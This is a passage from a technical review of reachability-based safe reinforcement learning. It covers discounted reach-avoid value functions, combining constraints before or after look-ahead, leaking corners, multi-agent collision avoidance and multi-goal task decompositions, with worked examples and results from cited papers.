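This follows directly from the discounted Bellman equation. The Q-learning rule printed in the paper, however, takes a maximum over actions where that equation takes a minimum. Low values are good in the paper's convention, so the printed rule would value each state as if the agent always chose its worst next action. A state two steps from the goal would then count as failing if any action in between led to a hazard. The survey by Ganai and colleagues prints the update correctly, with the minimum.

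As with the avoid value, training usually starts with a low γ. In several of Hsu and colleagues' experiments, 1 − γ began at 0.2 and halved after every twentieth of the training until γ reached 0.999999. They report that when γ started at 0.99, convergence was extremely slow and the network did not learn the value well. On the particle task, the accepted region began close to the target and grew outwards. When the values were stored in a table on a grid of 81 by 241 cells, the region always stayed inside the true set. With a neural network it mostly did too, with some errors near the boundary. These errors are possible because the theorem covers the exact solution of the equation, not an approximation.

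### Discounting without moving the boundary

Li, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Infinite Horizon Reach-Avoid Zero-Sum Games via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, place the discount factor elsewhere:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max{ l(s), γ max over a of V(s′) } }

This formula multiplies the margins at step t by γᵗ, which is positive and so never changes their sign. They prove that, for any γ below 1, the update is a contraction and the states with a positive value are exactly the reach-avoid set. On the chain, the value is γᵏ, which is 0.5 at 69 steps and 0.13 at 200. The same formula covers the two simpler problems. If g is 1 everywhere, the states with a positive value form the reach set. If l is −1 everywhere, no value is positive, and the states with a value of 0 form the safe set. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* proves a continuous-time counterpart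 for reaching alone.

The sign is exact in theory, but a small approximation error can change it. A robot that waits in the bay forever has a value of 0, and with γ = 0.99 a robot 459 steps from the goal has a value just under 0.01. A network with an error of 0.01 can't reliably separate them. The method in the 2022 paper subtracts a small amount λ from the value at every update. The result is between λ and λ/(1 − γ) below the true value, so the errors from this change are on the cautious side. With λ = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, the chain's value is positive up to 238 steps from the goal and negative beyond that.

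A larger γ helps with distant goals but can make the value function steeper. The 2024 paper proves that the value function is at most as steep as the steeper of the two margins if γL_f is below 1, where L_f limits how far one step can spread two nearby states apart. In simulated drone racing and highway overtaking, γ = 0.95 met this condition without rejecting too many states. From starting states that the learned value function rated as successful, the trained policy won 89% of the drone races safely, compared with 80% for the better of two methods that limit a total cost. On the highway, it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 96% for the best competitor. These comparisons somewhat favour the reach-avoid method because its own value function determined the starting states. The policy still failed in 11% of the drone races, which shows how far a learned value function can be from the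 one in the theorem.

This form of the value limits how long the best policy can take to reach the target. For example, if the target margin is at most 1, γ = 0.99 and a state has a value of 0.5, the best policy reaches the target within 68 steps, because 0.99⁶⁹ is below 0.5. Its safety margin also stays at or above 0.5 on the way. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025) turns this into a guarantee for systems with up to five state variables. Its grid method computes a lower bound on the value that holds for every state in a grid cell, even if the computation stops early.

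### When outcomes are random

If the next state is random, the natural quantity to compute is the probability of reaching the goal without failing first. This probability is 1 in the goal and 0 in the failure set. Everywhere else, it is the expected probability at the next state under the action that maximizes that expectation. The bay is again a problem because its equation reduces to p = p, which any value of p satisfies. *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (2026) therefore assumes that there are no closed regions where the system can stay without reaching the goal or failing.

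Discounting removes the need for that assumption, but it can put the computed success probability far below the true one. In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) learn a value that is a guaranteed lower bound on the success probability. Each successful run contributes γᵀ instead of 1, where T is the number of steps to the goal. If an agent always succeeds after 200 steps and γ is 0.99, the bound is only 13%. They compensate by dividing by the average of γᵀ over successful runs. This brings the figure closer to the true probability, but it relies on an approximation, so the result is no longer a guaranteed bound.

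### The particle experiments

In 2021, Hsu and colleagues used the particle task to compare the reach-avoid objective with the sparse, summed signal described earlier. They trained each version 50 times for 400,000 updates and tested every run from 1,281 starting positions.

The summed agent received a reward of 1 for entering the target and a penalty of ρ for each step into the failure set. It did reasonably well with ρ = 1, but with ρ = 0.1 it learned much more slowly than the reach-avoid agent. An illustrative calculation suggests why the low penalty is a problem. Episodes ended only at the outer boundary, so the particle could fly through an obstacle and continue. Suppose it spends five steps inside an obstacle and enters the target ten steps after the first of them. With the summed agent's discount factor, γ = 0.95, the discounted penalties total 0.45 and the discounted reward is 0.60,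 so crashing through the obstacle gives a higher return than never reaching the target. With ρ = 1, the penalties total 4.5, which outweighs the reward.

In the layout with two thin obstacles, the summed agent succeeded only from positions near the target when episodes ended at the boundary. When episodes ended at each collision, it also succeeded from the two sides of the map, but not from the region below the obstacles. The reach-avoid agent got almost all positions right, except some near the upper edge of the reach-avoid set.

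The sums in this experiment were only proxies for the task, but a sum can also encode it exactly. If an episode ends at the first arrival or failure, with a reward of 1 for arrival, no other rewards and no discount, the expected total is the probability of success. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* (2026) proves a more general equivalence, in which an additive reward reproduces the reach-avoid probability exactly. The two agents also had different discount factors, 0.95 and 0.9999, and at 0.95 a reward 60 steps away counts for about 5% of its full value. The experiment therefore shows that a summed cost takes careful tuning and that margins make the task easier to specify, but not that sums cannot express the task.

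### Which formulation to use

Avoidance suits requirements with no natural end, such as a drone that must never leave its airspace, or a safety filter for an agent that gets its task from a separate reward. It gives the agent no reason to act, because idling in a safe place fully satisfies it. Reach-avoid suits tasks that finish, such as landing, docking or overtaking. Li and colleagues (2022) note that requiring safety forever can be too strict for these tasks, since it rules out policies that fail only after reaching the goal.

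The corresponding weakness of reach-avoid is that it ignores everything after arrival. Suppose the car approaching a wall can brake at 2 m/s² and its goal is to be within 2 m of the wall, so l = 2 − d. If it starts 8 m away at 6 m/s, it can't stop in time. But both margins are 1 when it is 1 m from the wall, so V_RA = +1 even though the car then crashes.

The remedy is to choose a goal region where the agent can stay out of trouble. Let the goal now be a speed below 0.5 m/s at a distance between 0.5 and 2 m from the wall:

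l = min{ 2 − d, d − 0.5, 0.5 − v }

Any car in this region can brake to a stop within about 6 cm. A positive V_RA now means that the car can reach the region without crashing and then stop, so it can stay safe forever. From 10 m at 6 m/s, full braking stops the car 1 m from the wall, and V_RA = 0.5. From 8 m at the same speed, V_RA is negative because the car needs 9 m to stop.

*Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) builds a safety filter on this idea. It assumes a known goal region and a simple controller that keeps the system safe from any state in that region. The system may leave the region as long as it stays safe. For example, a car that enters at 0.51 m from the wall, moving at just under 0.5 m/s, stops about 0.45 m from the wall, which is outside the region but safe. Engineers can often find such a region by analysing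 the system near a resting point. Reinforcement learning then only has to find the states from which the agent can reach the region under the worst disturbance.

With a suitable goal region, a finite simulation that reaches the goal without failing demonstrates lasting safety, as far as the simulator is accurate. A simulation of pure avoidance, however long, shows only that nothing has gone wrong so far.

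The discounting error also changes direction. With γ = 0.99 and steps of 0.1 s, the discounted avoid value accepted the car at 6 m/s from 8.1 m, which is too close to stop. With the same settings, the discounted reach-avoid value with the stopping region is about −0.45 at 10 m, so it rejects a car that could stop. Raising γ to 0.999 brings the value to about +0.40, which accepts the car.

A positive value proves that the agent can stay safe, but an agent with a negative value may also be able to. For example, an aircraft that can circle safely forever but can't reach any of the chosen landing sites is in the safe set and outside the reach-avoid set. Using a larger goal region, or several regions combined by taking a maximum, brings some of these states into the reach-avoid set. In other tasks, the agent can't remain safe in the place it has to reach, so the value function itself has to include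 the requirement to survive after arrival.

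## Combining before or after the look-ahead is computed

The engineer can merge the safety margins before looking ahead, as described so far, or compute a separate value for each requirement and take the minimum at the end. The two orders can give different answers, and when all the requirements must hold, the second can classify unsafe states as safe. However, the second order can require much less computation, because a single requirement often involves only some of the state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two problems with two variables each need 20,000 points in total, while one problem with four variables needs 100 million. Adding a requirement later also takes less work, because the engineer computes one new value and keeps the rest.

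### Why the minimum of the values can be too high

Let V₁ and V₂ be the avoid values of the margins g₁ and g₂, and let V_A be the avoid value of min(g₁, g₂). Under any policy, the worst combined margin over time is the smaller of the worst g₁ and the worst g₂. The worst g₁ cannot exceed V₁(s), which is the best that any policy achieves for that requirement, and the same holds for g₂. Every policy therefore scores at most min{V₁(s), V₂(s)}, and so does the best one:

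V_A(s) ≤ min{ V₁(s), V₂(s) }

The two sides are equal only if a single policy can keep both margins at or above the right-hand side. Such a policy may not exist, because V₁ and V₂ may come from different policies.

The smallest counterexample has three states. From the start, the agent must move left or right, and it then stays there forever:

left ← start → right

| State | g₁ | g₂ | V₁ | V₂ | min(V₁, V₂) | V_A |
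|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Left | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Right | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

Moving left satisfies the first requirement forever and moving right satisfies the second forever, so both separate values at the start are +1. But moving left violates the second requirement and moving right violates the first, so the joint value is −1.

The car approaching a wall can get into the same position. At 10 m and 6 m/s, it can stop with 1 m to spare. If a truck 3 m behind it holds a steady 6 m/s, the car can avoid the truck, considered alone, by keeping its speed and staying 3 m ahead. The separate values are therefore +1 for the wall and +3 for the truck, but the truck will reach the wall in under three seconds with the car between them, so the car can't avoid both.

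Sharpless, So and colleagues (2026), in *Bellman Value Decomposition for Task Logic in Safe Optimal Control*, prove the same inequality for a goal combined with a safety requirement, which covers the earlier example of a robot that could wait in a bay or drive through a hazard to its goal. They point out that the rules of logic apply exactly to a single run, since a run satisfies "A and B" when it satisfies both. A value also includes a choice of policy, and the policy chosen for A alone may differ from the one chosen for B alone.

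The inequality still makes the separate values useful for rejecting states. If any of them is negative, the joint value is negative too.

### Leaking corners

Researchers call the states where this method fails leaking corners, or leaky corners. *Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, presented in December 2025) applies the term to every state where the combined value differs from the true one, even if its sign is right.

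Their simplest example shows why the errors gather at corners. A robot moves on a plane at up to 1 m/s in any direction and must be inside a square 2 m wide, centred at the origin, at a deadline. The method splits the task into a horizontal and a vertical problem, each with its own limit of 1 m/s. For a robot at (2, 0), the split correctly gives one second. A robot at (2, 2) is 1 m outside the square in each direction, so both problems also give one second. But the robot has to travel 1.41 m diagonally to the corner at (1, 1), which takes 1.41 seconds. The split underestimates the time because it lets the robot move at full speed horizontally and vertically at once.

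He and colleagues find the suspect states by comparing the separate values. Suppose V₁ is the smaller one, and let the controls serve only the first requirement. The second requirement then does worse than V₂ by some loss Δ. If V₂ − Δ is still at least V₁, the first requirement remains the tighter one, the minimum is correct and nothing leaks. A leak is therefore possible only where

|V₁ − V₂| < Δ

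In the example, putting all the speed into the horizontal direction stops the vertical motion, so Δ is the distance the robot could have covered in the time available.

The repair then works on the full state, but only locally:

1. Flag the grid points where the values are closer than Δ.
2. Recompute the value at those points with the full equation.
3. Wherever the result differs from the combined value, recompute the neighbouring points as well.
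4. Stop when no more values change.

Not every point with a wrong value has to be flagged, provided that each connected patch of them contains at least one flagged point. On a 101 by 101 grid with a look-ahead of 0.2 s, 1,344 points had wrong values. He and colleagues flagged 1,001 of them, and spreading the repair to neighbouring points corrected the rest. The split and repair together took 0.165 s, compared with 0.336 s for solving the full problem directly.

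Their larger test is a safety problem in which a drone moving in a vertical plane must be clear of two boundaries, one horizontal and one vertical, at the end of the look-ahead. The drone has six state variables but only two controls, thrust and torque, and the two boundaries can require conflicting uses of them. Each subsystem has four variables, so at 21 points per variable the two subsystem grids have about 389,000 points in total, while the full grid has 86 million. After one step of 0.02 s, the combined value was wrong at 3.9 million points, or about 4.5% of the full grid, and the repair corrected them all.

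The repair time grew quickly with the look-ahead. For a look-ahead of 0.1 seconds, the split took 12 seconds and the repair took 251 seconds, partly because the repair code did not run in parallel. But leaks also spread as the look-ahead grows, and 0.1 seconds is far too short to tell whether a drone can stay safe.

Other methods err on the side of caution. For linear systems, the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) describes a method that computes a set of doomed states for each subsystem, extends each set to the full state space and intersects them. The result contains every doomed state and some that are not doomed, so the method keeps the safety guarantee but excludes some usable states.

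### Three aircraft

In collision avoidance, each pair of vehicles has its own requirement, so it is natural to compute a separate value for each pair. *Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) studied air taxis that cannot stop in flight, turn at no more than 0.1 radians per second and brake at no more than 1 m/s². The relative state of two taxis has five variables, and computing its avoid value took under an hour. Three taxis need nine variables, which is too many to compute on a grid.

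In the paper's example, two taxis near the edge of their pairwise safe set pass each other safely. When a third joins, the first taxi starts in a leaking corner, so the taxis come closer than the required separation even though every pair is still inside its own safe set and all three try to stay apart.

Choi and colleagues do not compute the leaking corners. They derive a condition that rules them out from one vehicle's point of view, using two values for each pair. The cooperative value assumes that both vehicles try to avoid a collision, and the worst-case value assumes that the other vehicle tries to cause one. A vehicle has no conflict if

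- the cooperative value is safe for every neighbour, and
- the worst-case value is unsafe for at most one neighbour.

The vehicle can then coordinate with that one neighbour, while each of the others can keep its distance whatever the vehicle does. To make this condition easy to check, Choi and colleagues convert it into a conflict range, the distance beyond which the worst-case value is always safe. The range is 1 m for small drones that must stay 0.5 m apart, and 4,600 feet for air taxis that must stay 2,200 feet apart.

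The complete system has three layers. A learned policy steers each vehicle and is penalized in training when more than one other vehicle is inside that vehicle's conflict range and getting closer. A second module picks the neighbour with the lowest pairwise value. A safety filter then corrects the policy's action for that pair alone. The filter is off for the first half of training, and the required separation starts at zero and grows to its full size, so that the policy doesn't become overly cautious.

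Choi and colleagues simulated two busy scenarios over the San Francisco Bay Area, with 25 runs for each method:

| Scenario | Used in training | Mean travel time (s) | Near-collisions (% of recorded points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 taxis merging | Neither filter nor penalty | 675.6 | 0.055 |
| 8 taxis merging | Filter | 617.9 | 0.042 |
| 8 taxis merging | Filter and penalty | 450.5 | 0.021 |
| 16 taxis crossing | Neither filter nor penalty | 987.4 | 0.058 |
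| 16 taxis crossing | Filter | 780.5 | 0.129 |
| 16 taxis crossing | Filter and penalty | 660.8 | 0.056 |

The full method was fastest in both scenarios. It was clearly safer in the merging scenario, but at the crossing it was no safer than a policy trained without any safety measures. None of the near-collision rates was zero, and the theory does not guarantee zero, because two neighbours' evasive manoeuvres can still interfere with each other.

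Drones that can stop in mid-air are an easier case. With eight drones, twice as many as in training, the full method had no near-collisions, while two competing methods had them at about 9% of recorded points. One of those two had to learn without a model of the dynamics, whereas the full method uses one. In a flight test with three real drones and two shared waypoints, the full method finished in 12.95 s. A policy trained without the filter but flown with it took 25.29 s, because the filter kept one drone away from a crowded waypoint and that drone had to go round again.

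### Which combinations are exact

A combination is exact when its operation can change places with the search for the best policy. That search is a maximum, and two maxima can always change places. The best policy for "reach A or reach B" is therefore the better of the best policy for A and the best policy for B, as Sharpless and colleagues prove. Without an opponent, combining the separate values afterwards has these effects:

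| Requirement | Combined value | Compared with the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Reach A or reach B | max | exact |
| Always A, or else always B | max | exact |
| Always (A or B) | max | exact or too low |
| Always A and always B | min | exact or too high |
| Reach A and reach B | min | exact or too high |

The last two rows can still be exact in some systems. If the car must avoid the wall and stay under a speed limit, full braking is best for both, so the minimum is correct. It is also correct for two robots in separate rooms with separate controls. Sharpless and colleagues prove that it is correct when the controls do not affect one of the requirements. This is why the current margin can be outside the maximum in the Bellman equation for the avoid value.

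Taking the minimum is also exact when the policy is fixed, because both worst margins then come from the same run. An engineer can therefore train one safety policy on the combined margin, then recover the detail it hides by computing a separate value for each requirement under that policy. The smallest of these is the policy's combined value, and the others show how much room each remaining requirement has. With discounting, the smallest value only approximates the combined value.

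### Always (A or B)

A run can satisfy "always (A or B)" without satisfying "always A" or "always B", because the requirement that holds may change along the way. Going round an obstacle is the usual case. Suppose the climbing particle from the reach-avoid task starts directly below a box 1 wide and 2 high, centred at (1, 4). It has to be below, to the left of, to the right of or above the box at every moment. This table follows it round the left side and omits the margin for the right, which is negative throughout:

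| Position | Below | Left | Above | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | −0.5 | −3 | 1 |
| (0.25, 2.75) | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2.25 | 0.25 |
| (0, 4) | −1 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| (0, 6) | −3 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Worst over the run | −3 | −0.5 | −3 | 0.25 |

The particle passes the box safely with a margin of 0.25, but every separate value is negative. The particle can't stay below the box because it keeps climbing, and it starts neither beside the box nor above it. Taking the maximum of the separate values would therefore reject a safe state. This error is cautious, but it would make every obstacle in the particle's path look impassable.

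A set is control invariant if, from each of its states, some control keeps the system inside it forever. An engineer who already has several such sets can safely take their union, which is also control invariant because each of its states belongs to at least one of the sets, and the control for that set keeps the system there. The intersection of control invariant sets may not be control invariant. In the three-state counterexample, {start, left} and {start, right} are both control invariant, but their intersection contains only the start, where the agent cannot stay.

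Ong, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSpace*, use unions of safe sets because several small sets are often easier to certify than one large one. In their simulation, a satellite with weak actuators had to keep its heat shield within a fixed angle of a given direction. One safe set surrounded the centre of the allowed region and four more lay halfway to its edge, each with its own backup controller. A filter using all five sets let the satellite follow a commanded path up to the edge, which a filter using one set could not do. Getting one continuous filter, instead of switching between controllers, also requires that wherever sets overlap, a single control satisfies the barrier conditions of all of them.

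### With an opponent

Whatever the two sides do, the combined score for "and" is no higher than either separate score, so the inequality still holds with an opponent, but the exact rule for "or" does not. Suppose the wind carries a balloon to one of two landing fields and the pilot cannot influence which. The balloon always reaches one of them, so the joint value is positive. But for each field, the wind can carry the balloon to the other one, so both separate values are negative.

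In *Exact Decomposition of Adversarial Dual-Objective Value Functions*, Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert (2026) found the same problem in tasks with two goals that the system may reach in any order. Without an opponent, the controller can compute the value of each order and choose the better one. In their counterexample, a disturbance alone moves a point along a line, and the two target regions swap places at time 2. If the disturbance pushes down, the point passes through target 1 and then target 2. If it pushes up, the order is reversed. The point always reaches both targets, but neither order is guaranteed in advance.

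A different decomposition still works. It first computes the value of the task that remains after the system first reaches a goal, then makes this value part of the target for the first stage. The controller doesn't have to commit to an order, because it starts the second stage from wherever the opponent has pushed it. Hirsch and colleagues prove that this decomposition is exact for reaching two goals in any order and for the reach-always-avoid task, where the system must reach a goal and avoid failure both before and after reaching it.

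They apply the second result to drug dosing. The blood's total exposure to a drug must reach a therapeutic level, while the concentration in the kidneys must stay below a toxic level. The opponent represents uncertainty about how fast the drug enters and leaves the kidneys. A reach-avoid controller reached the therapeutic level, but the drug already in the blood then moved into the kidneys and raised the concentration there above the toxic limit, even when dosing stopped as soon as the therapeutic level was reached. The reach-always-avoid controller met both requirements.

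The later paper *Exact Decomposition of Value Functions for Two-Player Games in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Hirsch, Sharpless and Herbert, 2026) gives a general condition for splitting a task into stages against an opponent. The condition is that obeying the first constraint for longer before moving on to the rest of the task must not make the task easier. Tasks with several goals in a fixed order meet this condition if the constraints stay the same or loosen after the first goal, but may not if the constraints tighten.

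Their counterexample has a goal that is open early and again later, with a new obstacle in between that matters only after the goal has been reached. If the disturbance pushes the system clear of the obstacle, the early visit counts. If it pushes the system into the obstacle, the system can still reach the goal later, and only that visit counts. The task therefore always succeeds in hindsight. But the decomposition requires a guarantee at the early visit, when the disturbance could still push the system either way, so it returns a negative value, which in this case is a cautious error.

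### Choosing the order

If a grid or a learning algorithm can handle the full state, the engineer should combine the margins before computing the look-ahead. Apart from errors due to discounting and learning, this is exact for any mix of "and" and "or" conditions that must hold at every moment.

If the full state is too large to compute the joint value over, the engineer can use the minimum of the separate values, which is exact when the requirements don't compete for the same controls. If they do compete, a negative minimum still proves that a state is unsafe, but a positive one is reliable only where one value is below the others by at least the loss Δ. Where several values are low together, the engineer has to recompute the joint value locally or, as Choi and colleagues do, keep the system out of such states.

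Requirements that change after training favour separate values less than it may seem, because an old joint value keeps part of its meaning:

| Change | What the old joint value still shows |
|---|---|
| A requirement is dropped or loosened, or an alternative is added | Every state it accepts is safe |
| A requirement is added or tightened | Every state it rejects is unsafe |

After a requirement is added, taking the minimum of the old joint value and the new requirement's separate value immediately rules out more unsafe states, but certifying the remaining states as safe requires computing a new joint value. When only the positions of obstacles change, Jang and Xiao's network avoids this recomputation while still combining the margins before computing the look-ahead.

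## Safety after arrival, several goals and longer tasks

Under a plain reach-avoid value, a car that touches its goal and then hits the wall can still count as successful, because the value doesn't depend on anything after arrival. Choosing a goal region where the car can stop solves this, but the engineer has to find that region first. In *Dual-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Novel Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Formulations*, Sharpless, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) instead put the requirement to stay safe after arrival into the value function. They split the task into stages and build the value of the later stage into the target margin of the earlier one.

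### Reach-always-avoid

In a reach-always-avoid problem, the agent must enter the goal region at some time and must avoid failure both before and after. The value is

V_RAA(s) = max over policies of [ min{ max over t ≥ 0 of l(s_t), min over t ≥ 0 of g(s_t) } ]

The agent may leave the goal again as long as it never fails. The smaller of the separate reach and avoid values can be too high, but Sharpless and colleagues prove that this procedure is exact:

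1. Compute the avoid value V_A from g.
2. Replace the target margin by l̃(s) = min{ l(s), V_A(s) }.
3. Solve an ordinary reach-avoid problem with l̃ and g.

The Bellman equation for the last step is

V_RAA(s) = min{ g(s), max{ l̃(s), max over actions a of V_RAA(s′) } }

This works because the run can be split at the step t where the agent gets credit for the goal. The worst margin of the whole run is the smaller of the worst margin up to t and the worst margin from t onwards. Actions after t can't change the worst margin up to t, so the agent should then switch to the safest policy, whose worst margin from t onwards is V_A(s_t).

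Suppose a robot can go to a ledge or to a field. The ledge is the better goal, but the robot can't stop there and goes over a cliff on the next step. In the field, it can stay forever:

cliff ← ledge ← start → field

| State | l | g | V_A | l̃ | V_RA | V_RAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Ledge | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Field | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
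| Cliff | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The reach-avoid agent heads for the ledge because the target margin l is +1 there and only 0.5 in the field. But V_A = −1 at the ledge, so the new target margin there is −1 and the reach-always-avoid agent chooses the field.

The same replacement corrects the example of the car with brakes of 2 m/s² and a goal within 2 m of the wall, without requiring anyone to design a stopping region. The car's avoid value is d − v²/4, so the new target margin is min{2 − d, d − v²/4}. From 8 m at 6 m/s, V_RA was +1, but V_RAA is −1 because the car can't stop in time. From 10 m at the same speed, it can stop 1 m from the wall, and V_RAA is +1.

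Sharpless and colleagues also tested a version of the climbing-particle task with a target box just below a wide obstacle. The particle can move sideways by at most half the distance it climbs. From the centre of the target, it climbs only 1 before reaching the obstacle, so it can move at most 0.5 sideways, but it needs to move 1.25 to avoid a collision. Agents trained on the plain reach-avoid value sometimes ended up where they couldn't avoid the obstacle, while the reach-always-avoid agent entered the target where it could still steer round it.

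An error in V_A carries over into l̃. Because the discounted avoid value is too optimistic, it can be positive at a state in the goal region from which a safety violation is unavoidable, and the agent will then treat that state as a safe place to arrive. The discounted reach-avoid update is conservative, but that doesn't correct the error when the goal is nearby. The theorem also holds when there is an opponent, as Hirsch and colleagues showed in their work on drug dosing.

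### Two goals in either order

A reach-reach problem asks the agent to visit two goals, with target margins l₁ and l₂, in whichever order works:

V_RR(s) = max over policies of [ min{ max over t of l₁(s_t), max over t of l₂(s_t) } ]

Let V_R1 and V_R2 be the best achievable values of l₁ and l₂ on their own. Sharpless and colleagues prove that V_RR is the value of reaching a single combined target with the margin

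l̃(s) = max{ min{ l₁(s), V_R2(s) }, min{ l₂(s), V_R1(s) } }

The combined target margin is positive where the agent is at one goal and can still reach the other. In the paper's example, a supply boat starts upstream of two islands and can reach either one, but the current is too strong for it to cross between them. Each island's margin is +1 on that island and −1 elsewhere, so V_R1 and V_R2 are both +1 at the start. However, l₁ = 1 and V_R2 = −1 at the west island, while l₂ = 1 and V_R1 = −1 at the east island. The combined target margin is therefore −1 everywhere, so V_RR = −1. If a side channel led from the west island to the east one, V_R2 at the west island and V_RR at the start would both become +1, and the agent would learn to visit the west island first.

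### Why the policy needs a memory

In a corridor with a goal at each end, a policy that depends only on the current state always leaves the middle in the same direction, so it repeatedly visits one goal and never reaches the other.

Reach-always-avoid tasks have the same difficulty. Suppose a robot stands at a fork. One branch leads to the target, where l = 1, but passes a traffic cone with a margin of only 0.2. The other branch leads away from the target and keeps a margin of 1. The best choice depends on the past:

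| | Past the cone | Away from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Target not yet visited | min{1, 0.2} = 0.2 | min{−1, 1} = −1 |
| Target already visited | min{1, 0.2} = 0.2 | min{1, 1} = 1 |

Sharpless and colleagues extend the state with the best target margin and the worst safety margin so far. For reach-reach problems, they instead add the best margin so far for each goal. They prove that no further information about the past can improve the result when the dynamics are deterministic.

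Their proof also gives a rule for acting in the reach-always-avoid task. The agent tracks the smallest of three numbers: the best target margin so far, the worst safety margin so far and the current V_A. It follows the reach-avoid policy unless the next step would lower this minimum, in which case it takes the safest action.

### Learning both stages at once

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is a common reinforcement learning algorithm that makes actions more likely when they turn out better than expected, while limiting how much the policy changes in each update. Sharpless and colleagues' version, DOHJ-PPO, makes three changes:

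- It adds a policy network and a value network for each simpler problem, such as pure avoidance.
- It trains all the networks together, using the current estimate of V_A to compute l̃.
- It starts the practice runs for the simpler problems from states that the main policy has visited.

Without the last change, the method did no better than constrained PPO, a standard algorithm for problems with cost limits. An avoidance policy trained alone may stay in states far from the goal, which makes its estimate of V_A near the goal unreliable.

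The tests used four simulated environments, each with one task of each kind:

| Environment | Reach-always-avoid | Reach-reach |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | Pass under a ceiling to a target without falling afterwards | Hop to a point ahead and a point behind |
| F-16 fighter jet | Fly through a target zone, then avoid the wall beyond it | Visit a low and a high target |
| Safety Gym point robot | Reach the centre of a box among eight obstacles | Visit two opposite corners |
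| HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner | Jump one obstacle, reach a target and avoid the next obstacle | Run to a point ahead and a point behind |

Of the ten competing methods, four handle constraints through penalties or cost limits, three are based on reachability, and three come from temporal logic and multi-objective reinforcement learning. Over 1,000 test runs per task from random starting states, DOHJ-PPO had the highest or second-highest success rate in every task. Most competitors usually achieved one of the two objectives, but few achieved both, especially in HalfCheetah. DOHJ-PPO also tended to finish in the fewest steps.

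The comparison depends partly on the objectives given to the competing methods. Sharpless and colleagues tried three objectives for constrained PPO on the two-goal task. The one closest to the true objective did worst, and one that added the best rewards for the two goals did far better.

They also tested HalfCheetah with random noise added to its velocities. In the reach-always-avoid task, at noise levels up to moderate, DOHJ-PPO's peak success rate was 8% to 22% above the runner-up's. At the highest level, every method did equally badly. In the reach-reach task, DOHJ-PPO led by more than 30% at every level except moderate noise, where it led by more than 15%. These figures come from the best of three training runs, so a typical run may do worse. The theorems assume deterministic dynamics. With random dynamics, the algorithm averages over outcomes at each step, which is an approximation.

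### Describing longer tasks

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements that extend over time, such as "fetch the key before opening the door". Each requirement has a robustness score, a number for a complete run that is positive when the run meets the requirement. The scores use the same minima and maxima as before. Here p and q are margin functions:

| Requirement | Score of a run |
|---|---|
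| Eventually p | max over t of p(s_t) |
| Always p | min over t of p(s_t) |
| q until p | max over t of min{ p(s_t), min over k ≤ t of q(s_k) } |
| Always eventually p | min over t of [ max over k ≥ t of p(s_k) ] |
| Eventually always p | max over t of [ min over k ≥ t of p(s_k) ] |

For margin functions, "and" is the minimum, "or" is the maximum and "not" is a change of sign. "Until" corresponds to the reach-avoid score, and reach-always-avoid corresponds to "eventually l and always g".

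The order of nested operators can change the score. Suppose a robot keeps leaving its charger and returning, so its margin for being there alternates between −2 and 1 forever. "Always eventually" scores 1 because the robot always comes back, while "eventually always" scores −2 because it never stays there.

Splitting a score into parts doesn't automatically split the value, so Sharpless and colleagues' paper on task logic derives rules for when it does. The most useful rule covers tasks of the form "q until the agent can start the rest". It lets the engineer replace the rest of the task with its value and use that value as a target margin. For example, "eventually always l" becomes two familiar problems. The first is to compute the avoid value of l, which is positive where the agent can stay in the goal forever, and the second is to reach one of those states.

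### A graph of values

For three goals in any order with a safety requirement, the target margin becomes

l̃ = max{ min{ l₁, V_{2,3} }, min{ l₂, V_{1,3} }, min{ l₃, V_{1,2} } }

where V_{2,3} is the value of safely visiting goals 2 and 3, and so on. Each of these values has its own target margin, built from the values for single goals, which in turn use V_A. The result is a graph in which every node is an avoid or reach-avoid problem that depends on smaller ones.

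Each non-empty set of remaining goals needs its own reach-avoid value, so N goals need 2^N − 1 values, plus V_A if the task includes safety. Three goals need 7, ten need 1,023 and twenty need more than a million. Sharpless and colleagues compare this growth to that of the travelling salesman problem. They point out that methods based on automata, which track progress through a task as discrete modes, show the same growth. If the order of the goals is fixed, N reach-avoid values are enough.

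Tasks that repeat forever need a loop in the graph. For a patrol between several places, the agent must reach place i at a moment when it can still go on to place i + 1, and after the last place it returns to the first. The ordinary discounted reach-avoid update may not be a contraction here, because the value would also appear in the (1 − γ) term. Sharpless and colleagues therefore introduce the reach-avoid-loop equation:

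V_i(s) = (1 − γ) min{ l_i(s), g(s) } + γ min{ g(s), max{ min{ l_i(s), V⁺_{i+1} }, V⁺_i } }

V⁺ is the highest next-state value that any action leads to. Unknown values now appear only in the γ term, so the update is a contraction.

The solution of the equation as printed does not always approach the true value as γ approaches 1, although the paper also states that it does. In a small counterexample, three states follow one another in a circle whatever the agent does. One is the goal, with l = 1, the other two have l = −1, and g = 1 everywhere. The agent returns to the goal every third step, so the true value of "always eventually l" is +1. With a single goal, V_{i+1} and V_i are the same function, and the inner maximum reduces to V⁺. The solution is then a discounted average of l, which at the goal is about −0.33 for γ = 0.99 and stays near that value as γ approaches 1.

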